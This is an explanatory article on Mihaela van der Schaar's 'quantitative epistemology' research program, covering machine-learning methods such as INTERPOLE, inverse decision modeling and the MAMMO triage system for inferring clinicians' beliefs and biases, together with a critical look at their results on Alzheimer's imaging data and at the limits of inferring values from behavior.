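# Mihaela van der Schaar's "quantitative epistemology": machine learning for understanding human decisions

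## How the program was named and framed, 2019 to 2021

Quantitative epistemology is what Mihaela van der Schaar's research group at the University of Cambridge calls its use of machine learning to study how people make decisions and to help them decide better. Van der Schaar is a professor of machine learning, artificial intelligence and medicine, and the group mostly studies doctors' decisions. In a 2020 interview with Omaar, *5 Q's for Mihaela van der Schaar*, she described earlier work on agents that compete for scarce resources with limited information. She also said that problems in medicine are often badly posed and their solutions hard to verify.

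The program's definition comes from the abstract of a talk she gave in July 2021 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. According to the van der Schaar Lab's *ICML 2021 IMLH workshop keynote* (2021), the group models how people acquire information, pay attention to it, hold beliefs, act on what they know and update it over time. The models are meant to reveal weaknesses such as cognitive biases, selective attention and poor retention of past experience. The group then hoped to build software that shows people information about the action they intend, the alternatives, and what would happen if they chose differently.

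Van der Schaar explains the name in *Quantitative Epistemology*, the slides for a 2021 keynote. "Quantitative" refers to things that can be measured, and "epistemology" to the study of knowledge. Philosophers who study knowledge mostly ask what it is and what justifies a belief. Van der Schaar's group asks a more empirical question, which is what a particular doctor seemed to believe, judging by what the doctor did. The lab used the same abstract that September for its *Aviva-Cambridge Mathematics of Information Workshop invited talk* (2021).

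### The basic terms

A woman comes to a breast clinic after a suspicious mammogram. The doctor can order a biopsy, ask her to have another scan in six months, or discharge her. Whether she has cancer is a hidden state, and the doctor has only indirect evidence of it, such as the scan, her age and her family history.

The doctor's *belief* is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible hidden states. Suppose they start at a 10% chance of cancer, and the scan then shows a feature nine times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by nine, which gives even odds, so the belief should rise to 50%. The doctor's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, at a belief of 50%, the doctor might order a biopsy 95 times in 100.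 Their *reward function*, or utility function, is a numerical score for outcomes they seek or avoid, like an early diagnosis, a needless biopsy or a missed cancer.

Computer scientists already had two main ways of learning from records of such decisions. *Imitation learning* trains a model to reproduce the recorded actions. With enough of the clinic's records, it might predict quite well who gets a biopsy, but if the model is a neural network, a doctor can't tell from its internal values why it made a prediction. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers from the actions the reward function under which they look best. It might find that the doctor acts as though one missed cancer were as bad as forty needless biopsies.

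That is more informative, but it usually assumes that the doctor is close to ideal in every other respect. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) object that a single reward function then can't capture the biases one might want to know about. In the breast clinic, a doctor who underrates the risk of cancer and a doctor who judges it correctly but dislikes ordering biopsies would both order few of them. An IRL model that assumes accurate beliefs would attribute both habits to a dislike of biopsies. In *Explaining by Imitating*, which covers a belief-modeling method the lab first presented in 2021, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023) make the related complaint that a reward function describes the task as a whole and tells a reader little about why a particular patient got a particular test.

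The group wanted to allow for *bounded rationality*, which means pursuing a goal with limited knowledge and limited capacity to process information. For example, a doctor whose estimate of the probability of disease rises from 10% to only 25%, when the evidence warrants 50%, may have the right goal for the patient and still order too few biopsies.

Jarrett and colleagues place this work within an older division of decision analysis. *Normative* analysis identifies the best decision, given the evidence and the stakes. *Descriptive* analysis examines how the doctor actually decides, compared with that ideal. *Prescriptive* analysis looks for ways to move the doctor closer to it, perhaps with a guideline or an on-screen reminder. They start with description, arguing that nobody can correct an imperfection without first describing it. Their framework for this, inverse decision modeling, fixes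 some features of the decision-maker by assumption and infers the rest from behavior.

### From replacing doctors to helping them

In her slides, van der Schaar follows a breast cancer patient through screening, diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and follow-up, and considers what the machine does and what is left for the person at each step. In what she calls the standard machine learning agenda, which aims to outperform and replace doctors, the machine does everything. The model recommends early screening, identifies a stage 1 tumor, estimates a 90% chance of surviving ten years, finds little benefit in chemotherapy and schedules a mammogram every six months.

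Standard decision support leaves the doctor in charge and supplies the same predictions as advice. In the slides, the doctor confirms the diagnosis and opts for surgery only, but overrules the model twice, deciding against screening and considering follow-up unnecessary. The doctor may have had information the model lacked or may have made a mistake, and standard decision support provides no way to determine which.

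Inverse decision modeling uses doctors' decisions as its data. Analysts can use it to audit past decisions, look for ones that seem suboptimal, and compare practice between doctors or hospitals. Van der Schaar calls this a surface-level analysis. Quantitative epistemology proper is meant to use the analysis to help doctors, by flagging information they may have missed, warning them of a bias, modeling what each individual knows, or helping colleagues communicate.

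In 2021 this last step was mostly an ambition. Van der Schaar listed six methods as the lab's work so far, and all of them describe how people make decisions, such as how timely the decisions are or what reward the person appears to pursue.

She sketched two feedback cycles through which the software might help doctors. The short one runs while the doctor is at work. The software shows the doctor a model of their behavior, possible biases and inconsistencies, and an explanation they can follow. The doctor responds with corrections, clarifications and ratings, and their next decisions serve as implicit feedback. In the breast clinic, the software might show that a doctor rarely orders biopsies for women under 45 even when the scans look bad. The doctor might reply that most of those women had already had one elsewhere, in which case the model would need to change rather than the doctor's behavior.

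The long cycle looks more like ordinary science. Researchers use models of many doctors' behavior to form hypotheses about how doctors decide, then develop these into a theory, which informs advice such as clinical guidelines. Doctors change what they do, which gives researchers new behavior to model. The slides contain no trial of either cycle with working clinicians. The van der Schaar Lab later carried the idea into its roadmap, *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*.

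### MAMMO and the division of labor

Van der Schaar's worked example of cooperation was a mammography system her group had developed before these talks. Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar (2018), in *MAMMO*, cite a study of more than 500,000 mammograms in which older detection software brought no significant improvement, because many radiologists either relied on it entirely or ignored it.

MAMMO (Man and Machine Mammography Oracle) has two parts. A classifier examines four X-ray views and predicts both the diagnosis and the assessments a radiologist would normally make, such as breast density and how suspicious the image looks. A triage network then uses those outputs and facts like the patient's age to estimate whether the classifier's diagnosis is reliable. If it isn't, the patient goes to a radiologist. Kyono and colleagues trained the triage network to send radiologists as few patients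 as possible while keeping the rates of missed cancers and false alarms no higher than those of radiologists working alone.

The slides describe two ways for a radiologist and a classifier to cooperate. In one, both read every case, as two human readers usually do in screening. In the other, called triage, only one of them reads each case. Kyono and colleagues tested triage on 1,000 patients held back from a British dataset of 8,162, most of them women recalled after screening. Among the 1,000 patients, 156 had cancer.

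| Who read the scans | Patients left to the radiologist | Cancers found, of 156 | False alarms, of 844 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 120 | 42 |
| Classifier alone | 0 | 61 | 33 |
| Random split | 572 | 93 | 45 |
| MAMMO | 572 | 120 | 41 |

Nearly all of MAMMO's benefit was saved time. It cut the radiologists' workload by 42.8% and missed no more cancers than they did. A random split of the same size would have missed 27 more, so the triage network had clearly learned which cases to give to the classifier and which to the radiologists. The only gain in accuracy was one fewer false alarm, with MAMMO getting 92.3% of patients right and radiologists alone 92.2%. Always choosing correctly between the classifier and the radiologist would have got 96.5% right, because in 4.3% of cases the classifier was right and the radiologist wrong.

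The group then tried a more cautious version that let the machine clear only patients it classified as healthy. In *Improving Workflow Efficiency for Mammography Using Machine Learning*, Kyono, Gilbert and van der Schaar required that at least 99% of the patients the combined system declared healthy were in fact healthy. Under that rule, the machine could handle 34% of the negative mammograms when 15% of patients had cancer, and 91% when 1% did. The 91% figure calls for some caution, because when only 1% of patients have cancer, a system could meet the 99% requirement by declaring everyone healthy without looking at a scan. The researchers also reached the 1% rate by removing cancer patients from a set of difficult diagnostic cases, and they acknowledge that this doesn't allow a direct comparison with screening.

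MAMMO is a slightly odd example of the program. Its designers used radiologists' past errors to train the triage network, but the system has no model of what a radiologist believes or why they err. For 428 of the 1,000 patients, it replaces the radiologist. MAMMO shows that people and machines can fail on different cases, which is a reason to have them work together, but it doesn't show why the doctor's reasoning should be studied.

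### Is variation in practice a problem?

The program is motivated mainly by differences in how doctors practise. Hüyük and colleagues open their paper with the large regional and institutional variation in clinical practice, which they link to rising healthcare costs. They present the ability to quantify different decision processes as a first step towards understanding this variation. Van der Schaar also lists finding its root causes among the program's goals.

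Many health organizations go further and treat variation as something to reduce. The economist Charles Manski (2017), in *Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty*, argues that they assume patients do better when doctors stick to guidelines, and he finds no analysis of patients' welfare to support this.

His first argument is that a guideline can use only the patient characteristics its developers have evidence on, while doctors often see more. For example, some American guidelines rely on a breast cancer risk calculator with eight inputs. It includes how many of a woman's mother, sisters and daughters have had breast cancer, but not the total number of these relatives, their ages, or anything about her aunts and grandmothers. If doctors knew the true risks given everything they observe and chose what was best for each patient, following the guideline could do no better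 than their own decisions and might well do worse.

Patients' preferences matter as well. Manski considers the choice between monitoring a woman and treating her aggressively, where treatment makes the disease milder without changing the chance of getting it. Let *h* be what treatment costs her if she would have stayed healthy, and *b* what it gains her if she falls ill. Treatment is the better choice once her risk exceeds

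*p\** = *h* / (*h* + *b*).

For a woman with *h* at 1 and *b* at 9, the threshold is 10%. For a woman who minds the side effects three times as much, *h* is 3 and the threshold is 25%. If both have a 15% risk, only the first should have the treatment, and an auditor who sees only their risk scores will find unexplained variation.

Manski goes further, arguing that when nobody knows which of two treatments is better, it can be reasonable to give different treatments to patients who look exactly alike. This guards against giving everyone the worse treatment, and if the assignment is random, it also works as an experiment. Guidelines don't settle what doctors should do either, because they conflict. When Manski wrote, one major American body recommended regular clinical breast examinations for women at risk of breast cancer and another recommended against them.

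None of this shows that doctors' judgment is sound, and Manski doesn't claim it does. He reviews decades of psychological research finding that statistical formulas predicted outcomes as well as clinicians or better, even when the clinicians had extra information. One explanation is that clinicians see too many exceptions to the rule. But those studies mostly tested predictions, not judgments about what patients want, and an inaccurate risk estimate can still lead to the right decision. Manski concludes that strict adherence and free judgment are both second-best, and the better choice depends on the setting.

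The program's approach partly answers Manski's objection. It doesn't require doctors to behave alike, and a model that separates beliefs from rewards could help distinguish a mistaken risk estimate from a different view of the side effects. The software promised in the 2021 abstract would also inform doctors' decisions without making them, which fits Manski's argument better than a mandatory guideline does. His objection about the data is harder to answer. A doctor may order a biopsy because the patient mentioned an aunt who died of breast cancer at 40. If nobody wrote that down, a model fitted to the records has to explain the biopsy some other way, and an excessive fear of cancer would fit the data.

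## Reconstructing clinicians' beliefs from records, 2020 to 2021

Van der Schaar's lab began with a separate method for each question about recorded decisions. Inverse active sensing is used to study how timely a doctor's decisions are. AVRIL, a version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for large datasets, estimates what reward the doctor is pursuing. Counterfactual IRL is used to study which what-if questions matter to the doctor, such as whether a fever would come down without antibiotics.

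*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) models a doctor who can order another test or settle on a diagnosis, and who may run out of time if the patient gets worse first. The model penalizes a wrong diagnosis, running out of time and each test. The method uses recorded tests and diagnoses to estimate how much weight the doctor seems to give each penalty. The paper demonstrates this in simulations. In one, the simulated doctor gave three times as much weight to missing a condition that could complicate surgery as to suspecting one that wasn't there, and the method had to infer this from 300 cases.

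The method treats the accuracy of every test as known and updates the doctor's beliefs by Bayes' rule. Jarrett and van der Schaar didn't think real doctors calculate like this, and used the calculation only as a compact way to describe behavior. But under these assumptions, as with IRL, a decision based on a false belief can be misread as a sign of an unusual priority. Hüyük and colleagues tried to fix this in 2021 with INTERPOLE (interpretable policy learning), which estimates how doctors update their beliefs as well as how they act on them.

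### How INTERPOLE works

The first part of the model describes how a doctor's belief changes after an action *a* and a result *z*:

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ Σ*ₛ* *b*(*s*) *T*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) *O*(*z*|*a*, *s′*).

Here *b*(*s*) is the doctor's earlier probability that the patient is in state *s*. *T* is the doctor's estimate of the probability that a patient in state *s* will be in state *s′* after the action. *O* is the doctor's estimate of the probability of seeing result *z* if the patient is in state *s′*. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the last step is to scale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

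Suppose a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, and the disease doesn't come or go between tests. A doctor who starts with a 0.50 probability of disease and sees a positive result multiplies the probability of disease by 0.7 and the probability of health by 0.3. That gives 0.35 and 0.15, which become 0.70 and 0.30 when scaled to sum to 1. A second positive raises the probability of disease to 0.845, and a third to 0.927.

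Another doctor might think the same test is right 80% of the time. After one, two and three positive results, this doctor's estimated probability of disease would be 0.80, 0.941 and 0.985. If both doctors start treatment once they are 90% sure, the one who trusts the test more will start after two positives and the other after three. They act differently only because they hold different beliefs about the same disease and test. *T* and *O* therefore describe the doctor's beliefs, which can be wrong about the disease.

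The second part of the model turns beliefs into actions. Each action has a "mean" point *μ* among the possible beliefs, and the doctor tends to choose the action whose point is nearest to their current belief:

*π*(*a*|*b*) = exp(−*η*‖*b* − *μₐ*‖²) / Σ*ₐ′* exp(−*η*‖*b* − *μₐ′*‖²).

For example, if the point for ordering a scan is at an 80% belief in disease and the point for not ordering one is at 20%, the boundary between the two actions is at 50%. *η* determines how sharply the doctor's behavior changes there. At a belief of 70%, the doctor orders the scan 62% of the time if *η* is 1 and 92% of the time if *η* is 5.

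A more conventional method would estimate *T* and *O* from patients' results, assume that the doctor believes them, and then look for a policy that fits the doctor's actions. INTERPOLE estimates *T*, *O* and the policy together. It starts from random guesses and calculates how likely each patient was to be in each state at each visit. It then adjusts the guesses to make the recorded results and actions more probable, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The estimates of *T* and *O* are therefore a compromise between what happened to the patients and what would best explain the doctor's choices, and can differ from how the disease really behaves.

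Using mean points also keeps the calculation manageable. If the model used a reward function instead, every adjustment would involve solving a planning problem about all the tests the doctor might order later, which Hüyük and colleagues show is impractical.

### Late diagnoses and unnecessary scans

The lab applied INTERPOLE to records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that follows older people with normal memory, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The dataset covered 1,737 patients with visits every six months. After the researchers removed visits that lacked a dementia rating or followed a long gap, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three consecutive visits each.

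The hidden state was normal functioning, mild impairment or dementia, and the action was whether to order an MRI scan. The model received a dementia rating at each visit and, if there was a scan, the size of the patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's. Because there are three possible states, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The point can move from visit to visit, forming a path for each patient.

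One patient had no MRI at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favored one. The MRI at the third visit moved the estimated belief to near-certain impairment, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the doctors could have known this 12 months earlier. They counted a diagnosis as late if a patient went without an MRI when the model gave ordering one a probability above 50%, and a later MRI made the estimated belief at least 90% certain. By this definition, 6.5% of all patients and 9.3% of those over 75 apparently had a late diagnosis.

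They also looked for uninformative MRIs, which they defined as scans where neither the actual result nor any other possible result would have changed the doctor's estimated belief much. About 19% of MRIs met this definition and may have been unnecessary. Among patients with signs of impairment from their first visit, the figure was 26%.

Both figures depend on the model being right. A scan counts as late only relative to the policy that INTERPOLE fitted, and as uninformative only if INTERPOLE correctly estimated what the doctor believed before the scan. The researchers didn't check either group of scans against the patients' later health.

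The researchers asked nine clinicians in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and China whether the pictures were easy to understand. All nine preferred a path of beliefs to a raw history of tests and results, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. The clinicians didn't know which method the researchers had developed.

The survey measured the clarity of the pictures more than their truth, because each question stated a hypothesis and asked which picture expressed it best. One clinician chose the belief path but added that the hypothesis was false. This clinician thought that the worsening dementia rating had already revealed the impairment, and that guidelines recommend an MRI mainly to exclude other causes, such as ones that need surgery. If so, a scan that leaves the doctor's belief about dementia unchanged may still have served its purpose. Another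 clinician pointed out that the belief path contained the least actual data, and that the three states are points on a continuum.

### A doctor who trusts the test too much

INTERPOLE's best result comes from a simulation, where the researchers knew what the doctor believed. The simulated test was wrong 40% of the time for both sick and healthy patients, but the doctor thought it missed only 20% of sick patients. This doctor tended to declare a patient healthy after two negative results.

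If the odds that a patient is healthy start out even, each negative test result should multiply them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so two negatives justify about 69% confidence that the patient is healthy. The biased doctor multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3, each time and reaches 90%. INTERPOLE correctly estimated the doctor's threshold at about 90%. A rival method that first estimated the test's true accuracy put the threshold at about 70%, which made an overconfident doctor look like one who required less confidence.

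A black-box neural network predicted when the doctor would stop testing almost as well as INTERPOLE did, so INTERPOLE's advantage was in recovering the doctor's beliefs. Nobody can check the recovered beliefs on ADNI, because the doctors' true beliefs are unknown.

The simulated data were also easier to learn from than real records, because Hüyük and colleagues gave INTERPOLE the doctor's starting belief, the value of *η* and the fact that the disease didn't change. They supplied the starting belief because it was hard to distinguish from the doctor's view of the test during training. This is a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether only one explanation fits the data. For example, a doctor who reads the test correctly but starts out 80% sure the patient is healthy will also be 90% sure after two negatives. On ADNI, the researchers fixed only *η* and estimated the rest.

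### Did doctors choose the scans?

INTERPOLE was not good at predicting who in ADNI would get an MRI. One measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen visit with a scan than to one without. A perfect model has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.50. INTERPOLE's area was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a black-box network trained only to imitate the recorded actions. Hüyük and colleagues take the small difference as evidence that an interpretable model loses little accuracy, if any. But neither model did much better than chance, which suggests that something missing from the data determined most of the scans.

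The study's own schedule is an obvious candidate. ADNI's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005), which governed the first phase, set fixed times for everyone's MRI scans. People with Alzheimer's had scans at 0, 6, 12 and 24 months. Healthy volunteers had those scans plus one at 36 months, and people with mild impairment had them plus two more at 18 and 36 months. The study was observational and used the scans to measure how brains change.

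A first-phase participant with the typical three visits, at 0, 6 and 12 months, should therefore have had an MRI at each one. If a scan is missing, most likely the patient declined it, the scan failed or the data are incomplete. The first phase planned to recruit only 800 people, so the lab's 1,737 participants must include people from later phases, when the schedule was different. By May 2014, the second-phase protocol (ADNI, 2010) no longer included an MRI at the six-month clinic visit and scheduled scans every two years.

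This badly weakens the lab's reading of the scans as clinicians' choices. A "late" diagnosis may only mean that the study had scheduled no scan for a patient's earlier visit. An "unnecessary" MRI may have given the researchers the measurement they wanted. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that uninformative scans are more common among impaired patients because doctors monitor them more closely, but in the first phase the study scheduled the extra scan at 18 months. The same objection applies to the comparison of risk groups in the lab's inverse decision modeling paper, which also uses ADNI.

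In response to doubts about what their model reveals, Hüyük and colleagues say they claim only to describe how a person is "effectively" behaving, not to find the person's real intentions. That is a reasonable defense of a model that gets a doctor's thoughts wrong but summarizes their habits well. It doesn't justify the ADNI figures, because calling a diagnosis late or a scan unnecessary implies that a clinician could have decided differently.

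### Tests by other groups

Researchers outside the lab soon predicted the same scans more accurately. For each visit, *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to turn the patient's history into a small logistic regression, a weighted sum of the current observations. A doctor can read the weights and see how they change as the history grows, but the network that produces them remains a black box.

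This method, CPR, scored 0.72 on ADNI. Deuschel and colleagues copied the scores for the lab's models from the lab's papers instead of rerunning the models. They list 0.62 for POETREE, a later method based on decision trees. They list two scores for INTERPOLE, 0.60 from its own paper and 0.44 (worse than guessing) from the POETREE paper. An ordinary logistic regression scored 0.66, better than either of the lab's models.

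Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, ran an independent comparison on 1,605 ADNI patients. They didn't include INTERPOLE, but they built a tree model of the POETREE type. They left out its final simplifying steps, which had drastically reduced its performance. The table includes only scores from models that each group ran itself.

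| Model, predicting MRIs in ADNI | Hüyük and colleagues | Deuschel and colleagues | Matsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPOLE | 0.60 | – | – |
| POETREE-type tree | – | – | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.66 | 0.66 (with a summary of the history) |
| CPR | – | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Black-box recurrent network | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The black-box network did much better in the two later papers than in the lab's paper. The groups prepared their data slightly differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but INTERPOLE probably matched the black box in 2021 partly because that black box was weak. An interpretable model can still do about as well as a stronger network, as CPR did in both later tests.

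Matsson and colleagues suggest that the unexplained variation in ADNI may come from differences between institutions and practitioners. The study's schedule seems a simpler explanation, and results in both later papers weakly support it. Deuschel and colleagues raised logistic regression's score to 0.71 by fitting a separate model for each combination of features at each visit. Matsson and colleagues raised it from 0.57 to 0.65 by adding running totals of past results and scans. Both changes give the model information about how far along the study a patient is, which would help it predict a timetable. Neither group tested this explanation.

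Hospital treatment records are a fairer test, because doctors do choose the treatment. Deuschel and colleagues also predicted antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive care patients. Here the lab's models beat ordinary logistic regression, with INTERPOLE scoring 0.65 and POETREE 0.68 against 0.57, although the lab's scores again came from its own paper. CPR scored 0.82, but much of what it learned was that patients already on antibiotics tended to stay on them. Matsson and colleagues found the same pattern in rheumatoid arthritis, where a patient's previous treatment alone predicted the next with a score of 0.95. A model can therefore predict treatment very well and still reveal little about why the doctor first chose it.

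## Measuring departures from an ideal, 2021

INTERPOLE estimates what a doctor believes and when they act, but it has no standard for what they should have done. Jarrett and colleagues added such a standard with inverse decision modeling (IDM). An investigator first states what a good decision-maker would pursue, and the method then estimates how the recorded behavior departs from that ideal.

### Fixing some parameters and inferring the rest

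IDM starts with a *planner*, *F*, a procedure that turns a description of a decision-maker into behavior. The description is a set of parameters, such as the reward function, how much the person discounts the future, and what they believe about the tests. An *inverse planner*, *G*, runs in the other direction, from recorded behavior *φ* back to parameters. The investigator splits the parameters into *θ*_norm, which they fix, and *θ*_desc, which *G* estimates:

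*θ*_desc = *G*(*φ*, *θ*_norm).

Putting both sets back into *F* gives the closest match to the recorded behavior that the model can express. Jarrett and colleagues call this a projection. A projection can lose information. If the model allows for careless doctors but not biased ones, it will represent a biased doctor as careless.

Earlier methods are special cases of IDM. In ordinary IRL, *G* estimates only the reward function, and the investigator fixes everything else at perfect rationality. In imitation learning with a neural network, *G* estimates the network's weights. With IDM, the investigator can also do the reverse of IRL, fixing the reward function and estimating the departures from rationality. Jarrett and colleagues argue that an investigator can often say roughly what a correct or incorrect diagnosis is worth, and would rather know how well a doctor pursues that reward.

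### A model of bounded rationality

Their main example is *inverse bounded rational control*. It models a doctor who seeks reward but finds it costly to process information, and who therefore maximizes

expected reward − *α* × (decision cost) − *β* × (model cost) − *η* × (belief cost).

Each cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

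| Property | What the cost measures | How a bias shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, 1/*α* | How far the doctor's choices depart from a default way of acting | An inflexible doctor acts much the same whatever the evidence |
| Optimism, 1/*β* | How far the doctor's view of the disease and tests departs from a neutral view | An optimistic doctor thinks the tests are more informative than they are |
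| Adaptivity, 1/*η* | How far the doctor's new beliefs depart from a default belief | A doctor who isn't adaptive settles on a diagnosis too early |

The default way of acting could be a clinical guideline, but in the experiments it simply made every action equally likely. In that case, the doctor's policy is

*π*(*a*|*b*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*b*, *a*)/*α*),

where *Q* is the long-run value of action *a* at belief *b*. If one of two actions is worth 1.2 points more than the other, the doctor chooses it 92% of the time when *α* is 0.5, and only 53% of the time when *α* is 10.

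Optimism works in a similar way on the doctor's picture of the world. Suppose there are several possible accounts *m* of how accurate a test is. The doctor gives each one the weight

*σ*(*m*) ∝ *σ̃*(*m*) exp(*K*(*m*)/*β*),

where *σ̃* is the weight a neutral observer would give it and *K* is how well things would go for the doctor if it were true. Take two equally credible accounts, one of which would be worth one point more to the doctor. At a *β* of 1.25, the doctor gives the favorable account 69% of the weight. At −1.25 they give it 31%, which is pessimism. At 1,000 they give it 50.02%, which is almost exactly neutral. The doctor then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so they can reason correctly from a skewed picture.

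### When to stop testing

Jarrett and colleagues tried the method on a simulated diagnosis. Half the patients are sick, and a test gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each test subtracts 1 point, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 36. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%.

An unbiased agent who knows the test's accuracy would compare these values:

| Positive results in a row | Probability of disease | Value of declaring disease | Value of testing again |
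|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 2.86 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.64 | 5.43 |

The value of testing again accounts for the cost of the test and whatever the agent might sensibly do afterwards, so this agent should test a third time and then stop. The paper's simulated agents were less sure of the test's accuracy, but the neutral agent also stopped after three positives.

Two biased agents stopped testing after two positive results. One was too optimistic and overrated the evidence. If the doctor in the earlier example thought the same test was right 80% of the time, declaring disease after two positives would seem worth 7.29 and testing again 6.82. The other agent read the evidence correctly but wasn't adaptive, and settled for less certainty.

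Jarrett and colleagues then applied IRL to the same behavior. As with the doctors who ordered few biopsies, IRL could explain the early stopping only through the reward. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.60 times the reward for a correct one, but IRL estimated this ratio at 2.70 (±0.31) for the optimistic agent and 2.60 (±0.29) for the one that wasn't adaptive. With a penalty of only 27 points, declaring disease after two positives would be worth 4.26 and testing again 3.95, so an unbiased agent would stop there too.

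With 1,000 simulated records, inverse bounded rational control could distinguish the two biases, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers generated the agents from the same model that they fitted, and they gave the method the true reward. IRL, by comparison, relied on a false assumption about the agents' rationality. The experiment shows that an investigator who knows what an agent wants can sometimes tell which bias it has, but with real doctors the investigator has to guess what they want.

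### Were clinicians pessimistic about dementia?

The lab also fitted the model to the ADNI records. It deducted 1 point for each MRI and awarded 2.5 points when the doctor became more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. The last column below shows what each estimate of *β* would mean for the two equally credible accounts described above.

| Patients | Estimated *β* | Weight on the favorable account |
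|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 56.4% |
| With the ApoE4 risk gene | 601.74 | 50.04% |
| Women | 920.70 | 50.03% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 50.01% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians were "significantly less optimistic" about these groups, and note that this is consistent with the known medical risks. In her slides, van der Schaar goes further and calls clinicians "overly pessimistic" about patients at risk. She uses this to illustrate the program's long feedback cycle, in which researchers then ask why clinicians are so pessimistic.

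The estimates don't show pessimism, and the method couldn't have found it, because pessimism requires a negative *β* and the lab searched over the logarithm of *β*, which exists only for positive numbers. In the paper's simulations, the neutral agent had a *β* of 1,000, with much larger rewards at stake. Taken literally, the estimates describe clinicians who were mildly optimistic overall and almost perfectly neutral about patients at risk, so if neutrality is the ideal, they came closer to it with those patients.

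Even the description "less optimistic" is weakly supported. The paper and its appendices give no uncertainty ranges for these estimates and no separate figures for men, younger patients or people without the gene. Once *β* is in the hundreds, changing it barely affects behavior, so the data can hardly distinguish 602 from 2,265. The number also depends on the investigator's units. If someone doubled every reward and also doubled *α*, *β* and *η*, the model would predict the same behavior.

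The researchers tested how well the fitted model predicted MRI orders. It scored 0.77 on a measure of precision and recall, against 0.81 for a black-box network, while the fitted model's probabilities were slightly better calibrated. Both differences were within the margin of error. These results make it less likely that the model badly misdescribes the orders, but they can't confirm its explanation of them. If the study's timetable determined most of the scans, *β* may reflect little about clinicians.

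### Values and biases

*Value learning* is the attempt to infer what people want, from their behavior or judgments, so that a machine can act on it. Researchers usually assume a model of how people's choices relate to their values, then infer the values. A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often. In inverse bounded rational control, researchers instead assume the values and infer the biases.

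A recent example of the usual approach is *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If the only assumption is that the learner's regrets become negligible over time, an observer can learn the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions rank. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets the observer bound the error in the whole inferred reward function. But, as the paper acknowledges, this assumption doesn't account for people's bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action exactly.

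Inferring a person's goals from their behavior requires assumptions beyond the behavior itself. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person plans. For example, a doctor who usually diagnoses patients correctly may want to make correct diagnoses and be fairly good at it. But the doctor could also want nothing and act purely from habit, want to perform exactly the actions they perform, or want to misdiagnose everyone and be very bad at it.

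All of these explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so more observation can't rule any of them out. This is worse than the familiar ambiguities of IRL, some of which go away if one watches a rational person in enough different environments. A machine that assumed nothing about human rationality could also do serious damage. Whatever it did, its losses would be at least half of the worst possible according to some reward function compatible with everything it had observed.

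Choosing the simplest explanation would not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the doctor's behavior, and the habit explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest possible. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. The explanation in which the doctor wants to misdiagnose everyone is about as long as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and has the doctor pursue the opposite of what they want.

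This part of the argument is less conclusive than the first because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann have to appeal to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has satisfactorily defined. Still, it's hard to see why the explanation people find sensible would be the shortest in a reasonable language.

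They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation, and compare this with David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People seem to share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a machine could perhaps learn how people plan from further data, but Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

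Jarrett and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as the reason an investigator must fix some parameters, but add that the investigator needn't assume perfect rationality. The lab uses the result as a constraint on how to describe doctors. Neither the paper nor van der Schaar's 2021 slides discuss value learning, the problem of how to give machines human values.

### When the assumed values are wrong

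Jarrett and colleagues anticipate the objection that they don't know what doctors want. Like Hüyük and colleagues, they reply that their description is only "as-if". The investigator chooses the reward, and the doctor behaves as though pursuing it with these biases.

This answer works well for an audit, because a hospital that has decided how bad a wrong diagnosis is may want to know which doctors fall short of its standard, whatever their reasons. But calling a doctor optimistic or pessimistic gives a reason, and it can be the wrong one. Suppose an unbiased doctor thinks a wrong diagnosis costs 27 points, perhaps because colleagues catch most errors before they do harm. This doctor is right to stop after two positive tests. An investigator who fixes the penalty at 36 and fits the model will wrongly conclude that the doctor is too optimistic or not adaptive enough. IRL had led to the opposite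 error, in which a bias was taken for an unusual value.

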